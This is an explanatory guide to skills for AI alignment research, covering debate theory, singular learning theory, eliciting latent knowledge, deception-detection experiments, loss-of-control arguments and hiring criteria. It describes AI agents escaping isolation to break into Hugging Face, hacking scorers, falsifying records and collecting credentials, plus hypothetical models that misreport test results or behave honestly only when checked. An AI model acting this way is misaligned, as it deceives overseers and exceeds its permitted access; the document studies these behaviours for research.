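Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, and in particular when checking an answer is easier than finding one. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* applies it to debate, a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their judges. In one version, a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each a probability. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats until a person can check what remains. The main theorem is that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

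The theorem requires that the answer not depend on tiny errors in the probabilities and that the estimator have more computing power than the prover. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and AISI asks researchers to show that this is unavoidable or find a counterexample. AISI also says most practical computations will contain at least one unstable step. Someone who cannot follow the proof might mistake a theorem about idealised players for a guarantee about trained models.

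Debate uses the idea of equilibrium from game theory. Economists contribute more directly through mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues on designing such rules for deployed AI systems. They will also study how developers could influence a system by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

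Agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and reason about itself, uses decision theory and logic. It was the main research focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2013. One MIRI result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In MIRI's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate does cooperate with a copy of itself. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

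Formal verification also uses logic, but for checking software. An engineer writes a precise specification, produces a proof that a program meets it, and has a proof checker confirm every step. ARIA's projects include hardware-level verification of AI systems and a benchmark for software verification. In work on compact proofs, researchers use an account of how a small neural network operates to prove a minimum accuracy for it without testing every input. The harder problem for alignment is writing the specification, because nobody has a formal definition of "does not deceive its users".

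ARC studies what it calls formal heuristic arguments, which fall between proof and interpretability. A computer could check these arguments like proofs, but new information can overturn them. Suppose two conditions inside a network each hold for one input in a thousand. With no known link between them, a heuristic argument would give an estimate that both hold for one input in a million, and that estimate would change if someone found a common cause. Such estimates could help with failures too rare to appear in testing, and ARC has published a method for estimating low probabilities in language models. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists current projects such as estimating a simple network's expected output from its internal mechanism and finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms.

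### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks, according to AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Timaeus, a team of about 20 people, uses SLT for interpretability and alignment.

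If a model has one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. At ε = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval for w⁴ is ten times as long. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the settings with loss below ε form a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose volume scales as ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2. A model with a lower coefficient therefore behaves as if it had fewer parameters.

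The coefficient matters because Bayesian inference weighs parameter settings by how well they explain the data. After n examples, settings whose average loss is well over 1/n above the minimum have almost no weight. The total weight of a region is therefore roughly e^(−nL), where L is its minimum loss, times the volume of settings within 1/n of that minimum, which scales as n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives a cost of

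nL + λ ln n,

and inference favours the region with the lowest cost.

Inference can therefore favour a simpler but less accurate solution. Suppose solution A has a coefficient of 10 and solution B a coefficient of 100, but A's loss is 0.001 higher per example. After 100,000 examples, A's poorer fit counts 100 against it, while its simplicity counts 90 × ln(100,000) ≈ 1,036 in its favour, so inference favours A. After 10 million examples the figures are 10,000 and 1,451, so inference favours B. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this preference for simplicity is a danger for alignment, because human values are complex and many sets of training data may allow a simpler, dangerous alternative.

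The argument has a gap, since engineers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, and how closely the two agree is partly an empirical question. The coefficient is also hard to measure. Nobody can compute a volume across billions of weights, so researchers take random steps around the trained weights, with a pull back towards low loss, and estimate the coefficient from the losses they record. AISI lists as an open problem whether such measurements can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty.

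### What theory groups ask of applicants

ARC and Timaeus both recruit people who have never worked on their particular theories, provided that they have enough mathematics:

| Position | Mathematics requested | Helpful but not required |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at ARC | Strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science | Empirical machine learning |
| MATS fellow at ARC | Level of a strong undergraduate in those subjects at a top-20 university | Machine learning theory, experiments on small networks |
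| Theorist at Timaeus | Graduate degree, preferably a PhD, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science; ability to prove theorems | Programming, especially with proof languages such as Lean |
| Computational statistician at Timaeus | Deep expertise in sampling methods for problems with many dimensions | In-depth knowledge of SLT |

ARC mostly hires through visiting positions of about 10 weeks and sets much higher requirements for people who want a permanent post immediately. It expects undergraduate-level knowledge from its fellows, which is less than outsiders might expect, but it also prefers fellows who can work productively without a formal problem statement, a skill few undergraduate courses teach. In its *early 2022 hiring round*, ARC asked for broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science because it often takes its test cases and counterexamples from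 those fields. Timaeus's requirements come from a hiring round that closed in April 2026, in which it accepted equivalent experience in place of a graduate degree.

Other groups ask for more evidence of research. LawZero's *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* requires a PhD and a research record. ALTER's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, an earlier advertisement for a researcher to work with Kosoy, required candidates to have proved original, non-trivial theorems but did not insist on a doctorate. Simplex's *Research Scientist* asks for both rigorous mathematics and hands-on work with real models and data.

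MIRI no longer recruits mainly for mathematics. It moved to engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017–2020 and has since made policy and communications its top priority. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team. It asked for experience in research or policy and the ability to work independently, but did not require mathematics. People who want to work on agent foundations now have to look elsewhere, for example to the theory track at MATS.

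AISI funds outside researchers as well as employing its own. For its first round in 2025, AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people new to alignment, but they had to apply through a university, non-profit or company and list up to five relevant research outputs. AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical outputs and the team's ability to deliver. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. When it announced the awards, AISI promised another round in summer 2026. However, AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

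### How much mathematics to learn

Supporters of heavy preparation expect experiments on today's models to leave important questions open. MATS bases its theory track on the view that scaling up current empirical methods will not settle questions about agency, trust and the structure of cognition. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI to the steam engine, which engineers needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. Unlike an experiment, a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems too capable for people to test safely. How useful this is depends on whether real systems meet the assumptions, and the debate theorem shows how hard that can be.

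The hiring criteria at ARC and Timaeus show that both groups are willing to teach alignment or SLT to someone who already knows mathematics, which suggests that they find mathematics harder to teach on the job. Timaeus also says that its main bottleneck is now checking work done by AI assistants, and theorists need to be able to follow a proof to check it.

The argument against studying more mathematics is mainly about time. Anthropic wants fellows with a strong technical background who can implement ideas quickly, and mathematics is only one of several subjects it accepts. A year of experiments would help such an applicant far more than a year of algebraic geometry. There are also few theoretical jobs. In 2025 ARC had four permanent staff. Timaeus's 2026 round offered three research scientist posts and listed three candidate profiles, one of them for a theorist.

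Theorists warn that mathematics alone is not enough. Abram Demski, who runs an agent foundations stream at MATS, says that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Philosophical skill helps a researcher see which theorems would be useful, and mathematical skill helps them produce and evaluate proofs. Another theory mentor at MATS, who studies how groups of agents interact, requires no particular qualifications and looks for clear and curious thinking.

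MIRI's change of direction is weaker evidence against mathematics than it may seem. MIRI says it moved to policy because that looked like the most promising way to serve its mission, which doesn't imply that its theorems were unsound.

Because the specialised fields overlap so little, it makes sense to learn the shared subjects first and a specialised field only after choosing a programme. ARC suggests that potential applicants look at its published research problems to see whether they could contribute. Some of these problems, such as those on matrix completion, are purely mathematical and unusually difficult, while others are informal questions that require finding the right definition.

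## Conceptual and philosophical reasoning

Many important questions in alignment start out too vague to settle by proof or experiment. Conceptual reasoning is the skill of turning such a question into a claim that an argument or observation could refute. A researcher without it can write correct code and still mislead people, for example by announcing a detector for "deception" after training it on examples of something else.

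### From "is this model deceptive?" to a test

Conceptual work has five steps: defining the vague term, stating a claim, looking for the strongest counterexample, finding an observation that would distinguish between rival explanations, and revising the claim.

Suppose a coding assistant tells a user that all tests pass, although the log it has just read shows three failures. Its prompt cast it as Sam, a freelance programmer anxious to keep a client who will reject the work if any test fails. Someone asks whether the model is deceptive.

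Saying that a model deceived a user could mean that it said something false, that it said something it believes to be false, or that it intended the user to form a false belief. It could also cover true statements that mislead, such as "I ran the full test suite" from a model that doesn't mention that some tests failed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage, uses the narrower category of "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and leaves out intent and misleading truths. This definition misses a model that misleads people with true statements, but researchers can test for knowing falsehoods once they define "believes". By one criterion in the study, a model believes a fact if it has a low loss on training text that it could predict well only by absorbing that fact. Beliefs about a test log in the prompt need a different criterion. A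 researcher might say that the model believes some tests failed if it can use that information, for instance by giving the right number of failures when asked.

The claim is then that the model, in its ordinary role as an assistant, reports that all tests pass while believing that some failed.

A false report could also have other causes. The model may have misread a long log, which would be an error. It may have written what Sam would say, which would be role-play. Or it may have written "all tests pass" regardless of the log, imitating how such reports usually end in its training text.

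Role-play is the hardest of these because researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares a statement with the assistant's default beliefs, even when the statement fits the character the model is playing. By this standard, Sam's report could be a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model may treat such a prompt as a fiction-writing exercise, in which case there may be no deceptive intent to detect. When asked, larger and newer models generally rated most of the scenarios in MASK, a benchmark of how readily models lie, as unconvincing. The two approaches can classify the same transcript differently, so a team has to choose between them before it labels any data.

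The next step is to find changes to the prompt that would affect the four explanations differently:

| Change | Error | Role-play | Imitation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a new copy of the model only the log and ask how many tests failed | Wrong count | Right count | Right count | Right count |
| Remove Sam but keep the threat of rejection | No change | False reports stop | No change | No change |
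| Ask for the number of failures instead of a written report | No change | No change | False reports stop | No change |
| Say that the client will accept failed tests | No change | False reports fall | No change | False reports fall |

Suppose the researcher runs each version 200 times. The original prompt produces 60 false reports, removing Sam leaves 57, and asking for a number leaves 55. Saying that the client will accept failures leaves 10. The new copy counts the failures correctly in 196 of 200 runs, and lying is the only explanation that fits all of these results.

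The sentence about accepting failures also draws the model's attention to them, so the researcher should check the result by trying a sentence that mentions failures but keeps the threat of rejection. If false reports fall to about 10 again, the drop was due to attention. A model that lies consistently is harder to identify, because it would give a wrong count to every question and look as if it had misread the log. The researcher could ask it to keep improving the code. If it repairs exactly the three broken functions while reporting that nothing failed, it has used the information it denied having.

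The revised, narrower claim is that this model often reports passes when failures would lead to rejection, even though it has usable evidence of failure. It is still unclear whether the model intends to mislead anyone.

Skipping these steps can produce unreliable tools. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that earlier probes failed to detect falsehoods under role-play, and that all of them showed weaknesses when tested for misleading correlations. It also introduced a probe that separated true from false statements under role-play.

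### Proposing a solution and breaking it

ARC, the theory group described earlier, has published the clearest worked procedure for this kind of reasoning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe it as a game between a builder and a breaker, roles that one person can alternate between:

1. The builder proposes a way of training an AI system.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible way that the system and its human trainers could reason.
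3. The builder describes what the system should learn in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead.
5. The builder can object that the case is implausible, by asking for details until it contradicts itself or by showing that training would produce the right behaviour after all.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

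The report applies the game to getting an AI system to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions might tamper with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. Since the predictor correctly forecasts the fake footage, it must in some sense contain the information that the footage is fake. The builder wants to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the predictor, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

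The first proposal is to train the reporter on simple scenes where people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. The breaker supposes that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The builder hopes that training will produce a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator can work out whether the diamond is in the vault. But training could instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude.

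Both reporters give the same answers on the simple scenes, so training does not favour the honest translator over the simulator. Mistakes by the trainers would favour the simulator, because if people mislabel 5 scenes out of 1,000, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 995. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines this conversation, and the system answers yes because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

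Christiano and colleagues then try three ways of getting better training data:

| Proposal | How it improves on the previous one | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, plans tampering that viewers would miss, and labels the footage | A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer now gives wrong answers in training | The reporter reasons as well as possible with human concepts, and fails when the AI exploits physics that people do not understand |
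| AI assistants help the operator to learn new science first | The operator can label tampering that the original human concepts could not explain | Training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire some knowledge than doing science, so the vault's AI still knows more than the operator |
| People adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage | People gain the knowledge that science would have been too slow to find | The best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people cannot use it to answer their questions |

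The breaker's case does not have to be likely, but it must be logically consistent and physically possible. The breaker must also argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the system knows the answer is wrong. The coding assistant in the earlier example would meet these conditions if it repaired the three broken functions while denying that any test had failed.

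Christiano and colleagues set this high standard because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also expect work on simplified cases to go faster than experiments.

In early 2022 ARC held a contest for outsiders to propose solutions, received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the proposals into families, each with a counterexample. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage, so its answers would vary without being any more honest. Most proposals resembled ideas ARC had already considered, although several contained tricks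 or counterexamples that were new to it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of the first counterexample. They call an answer honest if it reports what the system considers most probable, even if it is false. Suppose developers reward the answers their evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor some optimal systems over others, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system simulates the evaluator.

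The first result shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. It does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal computation. The proof also assumes that people and the AI use the same variables, so it does not cover the case where the AI has no variable for "diamond".

### Whether conceptual work should come first

Some researchers think the field's central questions are still too poorly defined for experiments to settle. Friedl and colleagues write that work on eliciting latent knowledge has "lacked a precise formal framework" to identify what it should aim at. The best support for this view comes from deception detection, where a detector's score means little if nobody can say which examples are deceptive.

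Paul Christiano also argues for starting early. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People would then probably have months or years to find another approach, with much of their attention on immediate threats. He thinks researchers could do much of the thinking in advance, and would not bet on the failures providing useful inspiration. But he doesn't want most researchers to follow him. He says scientific understanding should be "the large majority of work on AI alignment", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

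The main objection to conceptual work is that it lacks feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts "conceptual alignment research" with research that people can evaluate through "empirical feedback loops" or formal methods. He is discussing which research to hand over to AI systems, but conceptual work by humans is also hard to evaluate. Researchers can discover a wrong prediction about 200 runs of a model the same day, but a wrong argument about future systems may go uncorrected for years. Perez's advice to test ideas quickly and Nanda's advice to start research after a month of basics both rely on experiments to correct mistakes.

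The builder–breaker game partly addresses this, since a counterexample can defeat a proposal in an afternoon. However, the game cannot show whether the counterexample describes any real network, so researchers may reject a method that would have worked in practice. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The 2026 proof partly explains why the problem is hard, but nobody has found a solution that meets their standard.

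ARC has since moved towards claims that it can check. Its researchers compare their estimates of a network's behaviour with what the network does when run. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimation methods on random networks. Christiano calls the agenda falsifiable and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Experiments are also limited, because they correct only the errors that their measurements can detect. A team that labelled all of Sam's reports as deception could keep improving its probe and end up with one that accurately detects role-play instead of deception. The lie-detector studies needed both conceptual reasoning and experiments. Researchers had to recognise role-play as a separate explanation before they could test for it, and the tests then showed which probes failed.

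An exchange under Christiano's post shows how clarifying a definition can narrow a dispute. A commenter objected that current systems already fail to follow human intent, so it made no sense to give existing methods a 70–80% chance of continuing to work. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. The commenter said this cleared up most of the confusion, but also doubted that existing alignment techniques are much more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano also said that one of the main arguments against his own project is that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, so better implementation might significantly reduce the risk of takeover.

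For behaviour that today's models already show, it is usually better to start with a rough definition and a quick experiment, because the results will expose gaps in the definition. The case for working on concepts first is stronger for systems whose answers people can't check, where a misleading result might look like a success.

### Demand for conceptual reasoning

Anthropic is recruiting for this skill outside computer science through its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which is for researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. According to Business Today, fellows will build evaluations and reinforcement learning environments (scored tasks on which a model can train) for problems without a single checkable answer. Possible projects include philosophical cases in formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), the design of experiments in cognitive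 science, and cost-benefit analyses of regulations. The fellowship runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027, mainly in San Francisco, and pays between $100,000 and $167,000 for the four months. Applications are open until 28 October 2026.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, applicants need a PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience. They must already use Anthropic's AI model Claude and its coding tool Claude Code in their daily work. Experience building evaluations or datasets is an advantage, and selection includes a take-home exercise.

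The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran a fellowship for academic philosophers in 2023 that led to more than 25 papers. It has since started one for economists, legal scholars and international relations researchers. The route into alignment research is better established for people with technical backgrounds. Anthropic's main fellowship, which is for this group, has had more than 200 participants since early 2025.

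The new fellows will study how well Claude reasons rather than whether it is honest, but they will face a similar problem. Competent economists may disagree about whether a regulation is worth its cost, so a test cannot simply mark one conclusion as correct. It could instead score whether an answer identifies the assumption its conclusion depends on, and whether the conclusion changes when that assumption does. A model trained on experts' scores may learn what experts find convincing, as the human simulator learns what viewers would believe. One way to check for this is to plant a persuasive flaw in an analysis and see whether the model points it out.

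## Knowledge of AI risk arguments and threat models

The breaker in ARC's game has to think of ways an AI system could go wrong, and someone who knows the existing arguments about AI risk already knows some. Researchers use this knowledge to choose experiments and interpret results, whether or not they find the arguments convincing. Much of this knowledge concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them.

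### The argument for loss of control

Most versions of the argument rest on five premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with common beliefs and objections that he drew from interviews with researchers. His results give a rough idea of how many experts doubt each premise.

1. Developers will build AI systems that do scientific research and other demanding work better than the best people. The main objection is that current methods cannot produce such systems, and only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that they can.
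2. These systems will pursue goals, because a system that can carry out a long project by itself is more useful than one that only answers questions. Against this, 37% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own.
3. Some systems will pursue goals that nobody intended, because training signals only approximate what developers want. The usual objection is that developers will notice such errors and correct them, as they do with faults in other software.
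4. A system with unintended goals will tend to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and critics reply that a system with a modest task has little use for power.
5. People will be unable to stop such a system in time. The objection, which 35% accepted, is that people can always turn it off.

Differences over each premise multiply into a larger difference over the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, reaches 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each a 50% chance reaches about 3%. This may explain part of the disagreement among prominent researchers. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe and Yann LeCun's of effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade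 "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A researcher who knows the premises can ask which one two people disagree about and whether an experiment could help settle it.

### Other risks and threat models

Several other ideas come up constantly in the field. Reward hacking is behaviour like tampering with tests to earn a reward. Scheming is a stronger claim, that a model hides its real aims and behaves well when observed in order to keep them. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In a gradual loss of human influence, companies and governments hand AI one decision after another until people can't easily take them back, even though no system turns on its operators.

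Some of these ideas began in philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. For example, that agenda connects Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking to reward hacking in systems that researchers can test.

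A threat model makes a general risk testable by breaking it into steps. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports on an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Researchers can test each ability separately and, if current agents fail at one, watch for it in the next generation.

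### One experiment under two threat models

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to analyse data, and the agent sometimes falsely reports that it has double-checked its results. A team gives the agent 400 tasks, compares each report with a log of what the agent did, and finds 40 false claims. The team then retrains the agent, repeats the test and finds 20.

One possible cause is that the people who rated the agent's reports liked the phrase "I double-checked the results" and never looked at the logs, so training reinforced the phrase. Another possibility is that the agent is hiding a goal from its developers and makes false reports when the truth might lead them to discover or change that goal.

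If the cause is a training error, the average rate of false claims is a sensible measure, and retraining has halved it. If the agent may be hiding an aim, the team also needs to know when it makes false claims. Suppose that in 200 of the 400 tasks, the agent is told that someone will compare its report with the log. Before retraining, it made 20 false claims in each half. Afterwards, it made one in the tasks that mentioned a check and 19 in the others. Retraining reduced false claims almost entirely in tasks where the agent had reason to expect a check.

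The agent could show this gap without having a hidden aim. If every retraining task mentioned a check, it may have learned to be accurate only on such tasks. The team can test this by retraining a copy on tasks that mention a check and tasks that don't. If the inaccuracy was only a habit, it should then disappear from both, while an agent with a hidden aim might still be inaccurate wherever some other cue suggests that nobody will look.

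The two threat models change most parts of the experiment:

| Part of the experiment | Error of training | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Random sample of ordinary work | Also tasks where the truth would expose the aim |
| Main measurement | Average rate of false claims | Difference between tasks with and without signs of a check |
| The agent's written reasoning | Useful evidence of what went wrong | Possibly misleading, so the team compares it with logs and activations |
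| Fewer false claims after retraining | Success, if the result holds on new tasks | Possibly better concealment, so the team keeps one detection method out of training |
| Test of the method | Compare versions from different stages of training | Plant an aim in a copy and see whether auditors find it |

The threat model also determines what researchers can conclude when tests find no problems. If an agent made false claims in 1% of tasks, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making none in 300 tasks. A team that sees no false claims in 300 tasks can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, as long as the tests resemble ordinary use. They don't if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, and running 3,000 tests of the same kind would not help.

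A researcher who considers only training errors may stop when the average error falls, and one who considers only hidden aims may spend months studying concealment when the problem is in the instructions given to the people who rate the reports.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of AI incidents to ask, among other things, whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether particular training runs reinforced its behaviour. Both questions mattered in a case METR had just investigated.

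In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

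The incident is strong evidence for reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies cheating on the tasks as a primary cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but mistakenly reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this cheating.

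The evidence on instrumental convergence is more mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes others that deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer would respond. This counts against a general drive for self-preservation, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will keep itself running only when that serves its goal.

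One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator was useful for doing so. Someone who knows the risk argument will recognise this as a version of the fourth premise, which does not require malice or a wish for power. OpenAI's early statement that the models acted without malicious intent and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026) therefore answers only part of the concern.

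There is much less evidence of scheming. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained falsified outputs. However, the falsifications they saw were small, easily noticed tests, and the agents were mostly targeting the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents also refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

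The incident also shows a weakness in the objection that people can always turn an AI system off. OpenAI stopped the runs after it discovered the intrusion, but the first message had appeared on 12 May. One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling an outage in early July did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, testing resumed, and the agents rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

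Other findings support the view that ordinary engineering will keep AI under control. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the incident.

The independent investigation also had limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They mainly examined the period from 7 to 13 July, so the explanation of how training contributed relies on OpenAI's account.

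### How many researchers know the arguments

Many AI experts know little about the concepts behind these debates. Field asked his respondents to rate their familiarity with four safety concepts and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Share unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
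| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data) | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract of Field's paper misreports this as the share who had heard of it.

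Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23. Respondents' views barely changed after they read a short passage about AI. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship where he did the study.

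Newer surveys are much larger but measure worry instead of knowledge. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their single greatest worry. A larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models came out (Tech Brew, 2025).

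A survey of 1,580 researchers by the research group AI Impacts seems to point the other way. In December 2024, the median answer to its general question about the worst outcomes was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results are compatible, because a person can consider a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about misuse happening now. The survey's wording may also matter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected that funding linked to the effective altruism movement had influenced how an earlier round framed its questions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that at least one survey should ask about existential risk.

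### How much context employers want

For many jobs, employers do not expect applicants to have studied these arguments for years. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several organization leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, a training organization, can provide enough context for talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience. They made an exception for technical research roles. Barnes does not explain why, but one possible reason is that researchers have to decide what to measure, which depends heavily on the threat model, as the data-analysis example shows.

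BlueDot interviewed more than ten hiring managers, and its article *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly says that applicants do not need years in the field but should be able to explain in their own words why AI risk matters. BlueDot recommends its free 30-hour course as preparation and says that employers see it as a strong sign of motivation. BlueDot has an interest in that conclusion, but the 80,000 Hours respondents recommended its courses independently.

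### Shared blind spots

If most newcomers learn the same arguments from the same few courses, they may overlook the same dangers. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from "rogue AI" instead of slow structural harms, such as growing inequality. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and centralization of power came second with 23.5%. A course that deals mainly with loss of control would therefore leave out much of what worries these experts.

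Researchers who share the same training can also miss useful methods from other fields. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It identifies limits in how the alignment community writes them and draws on methods that engineers already use for safety-critical systems.

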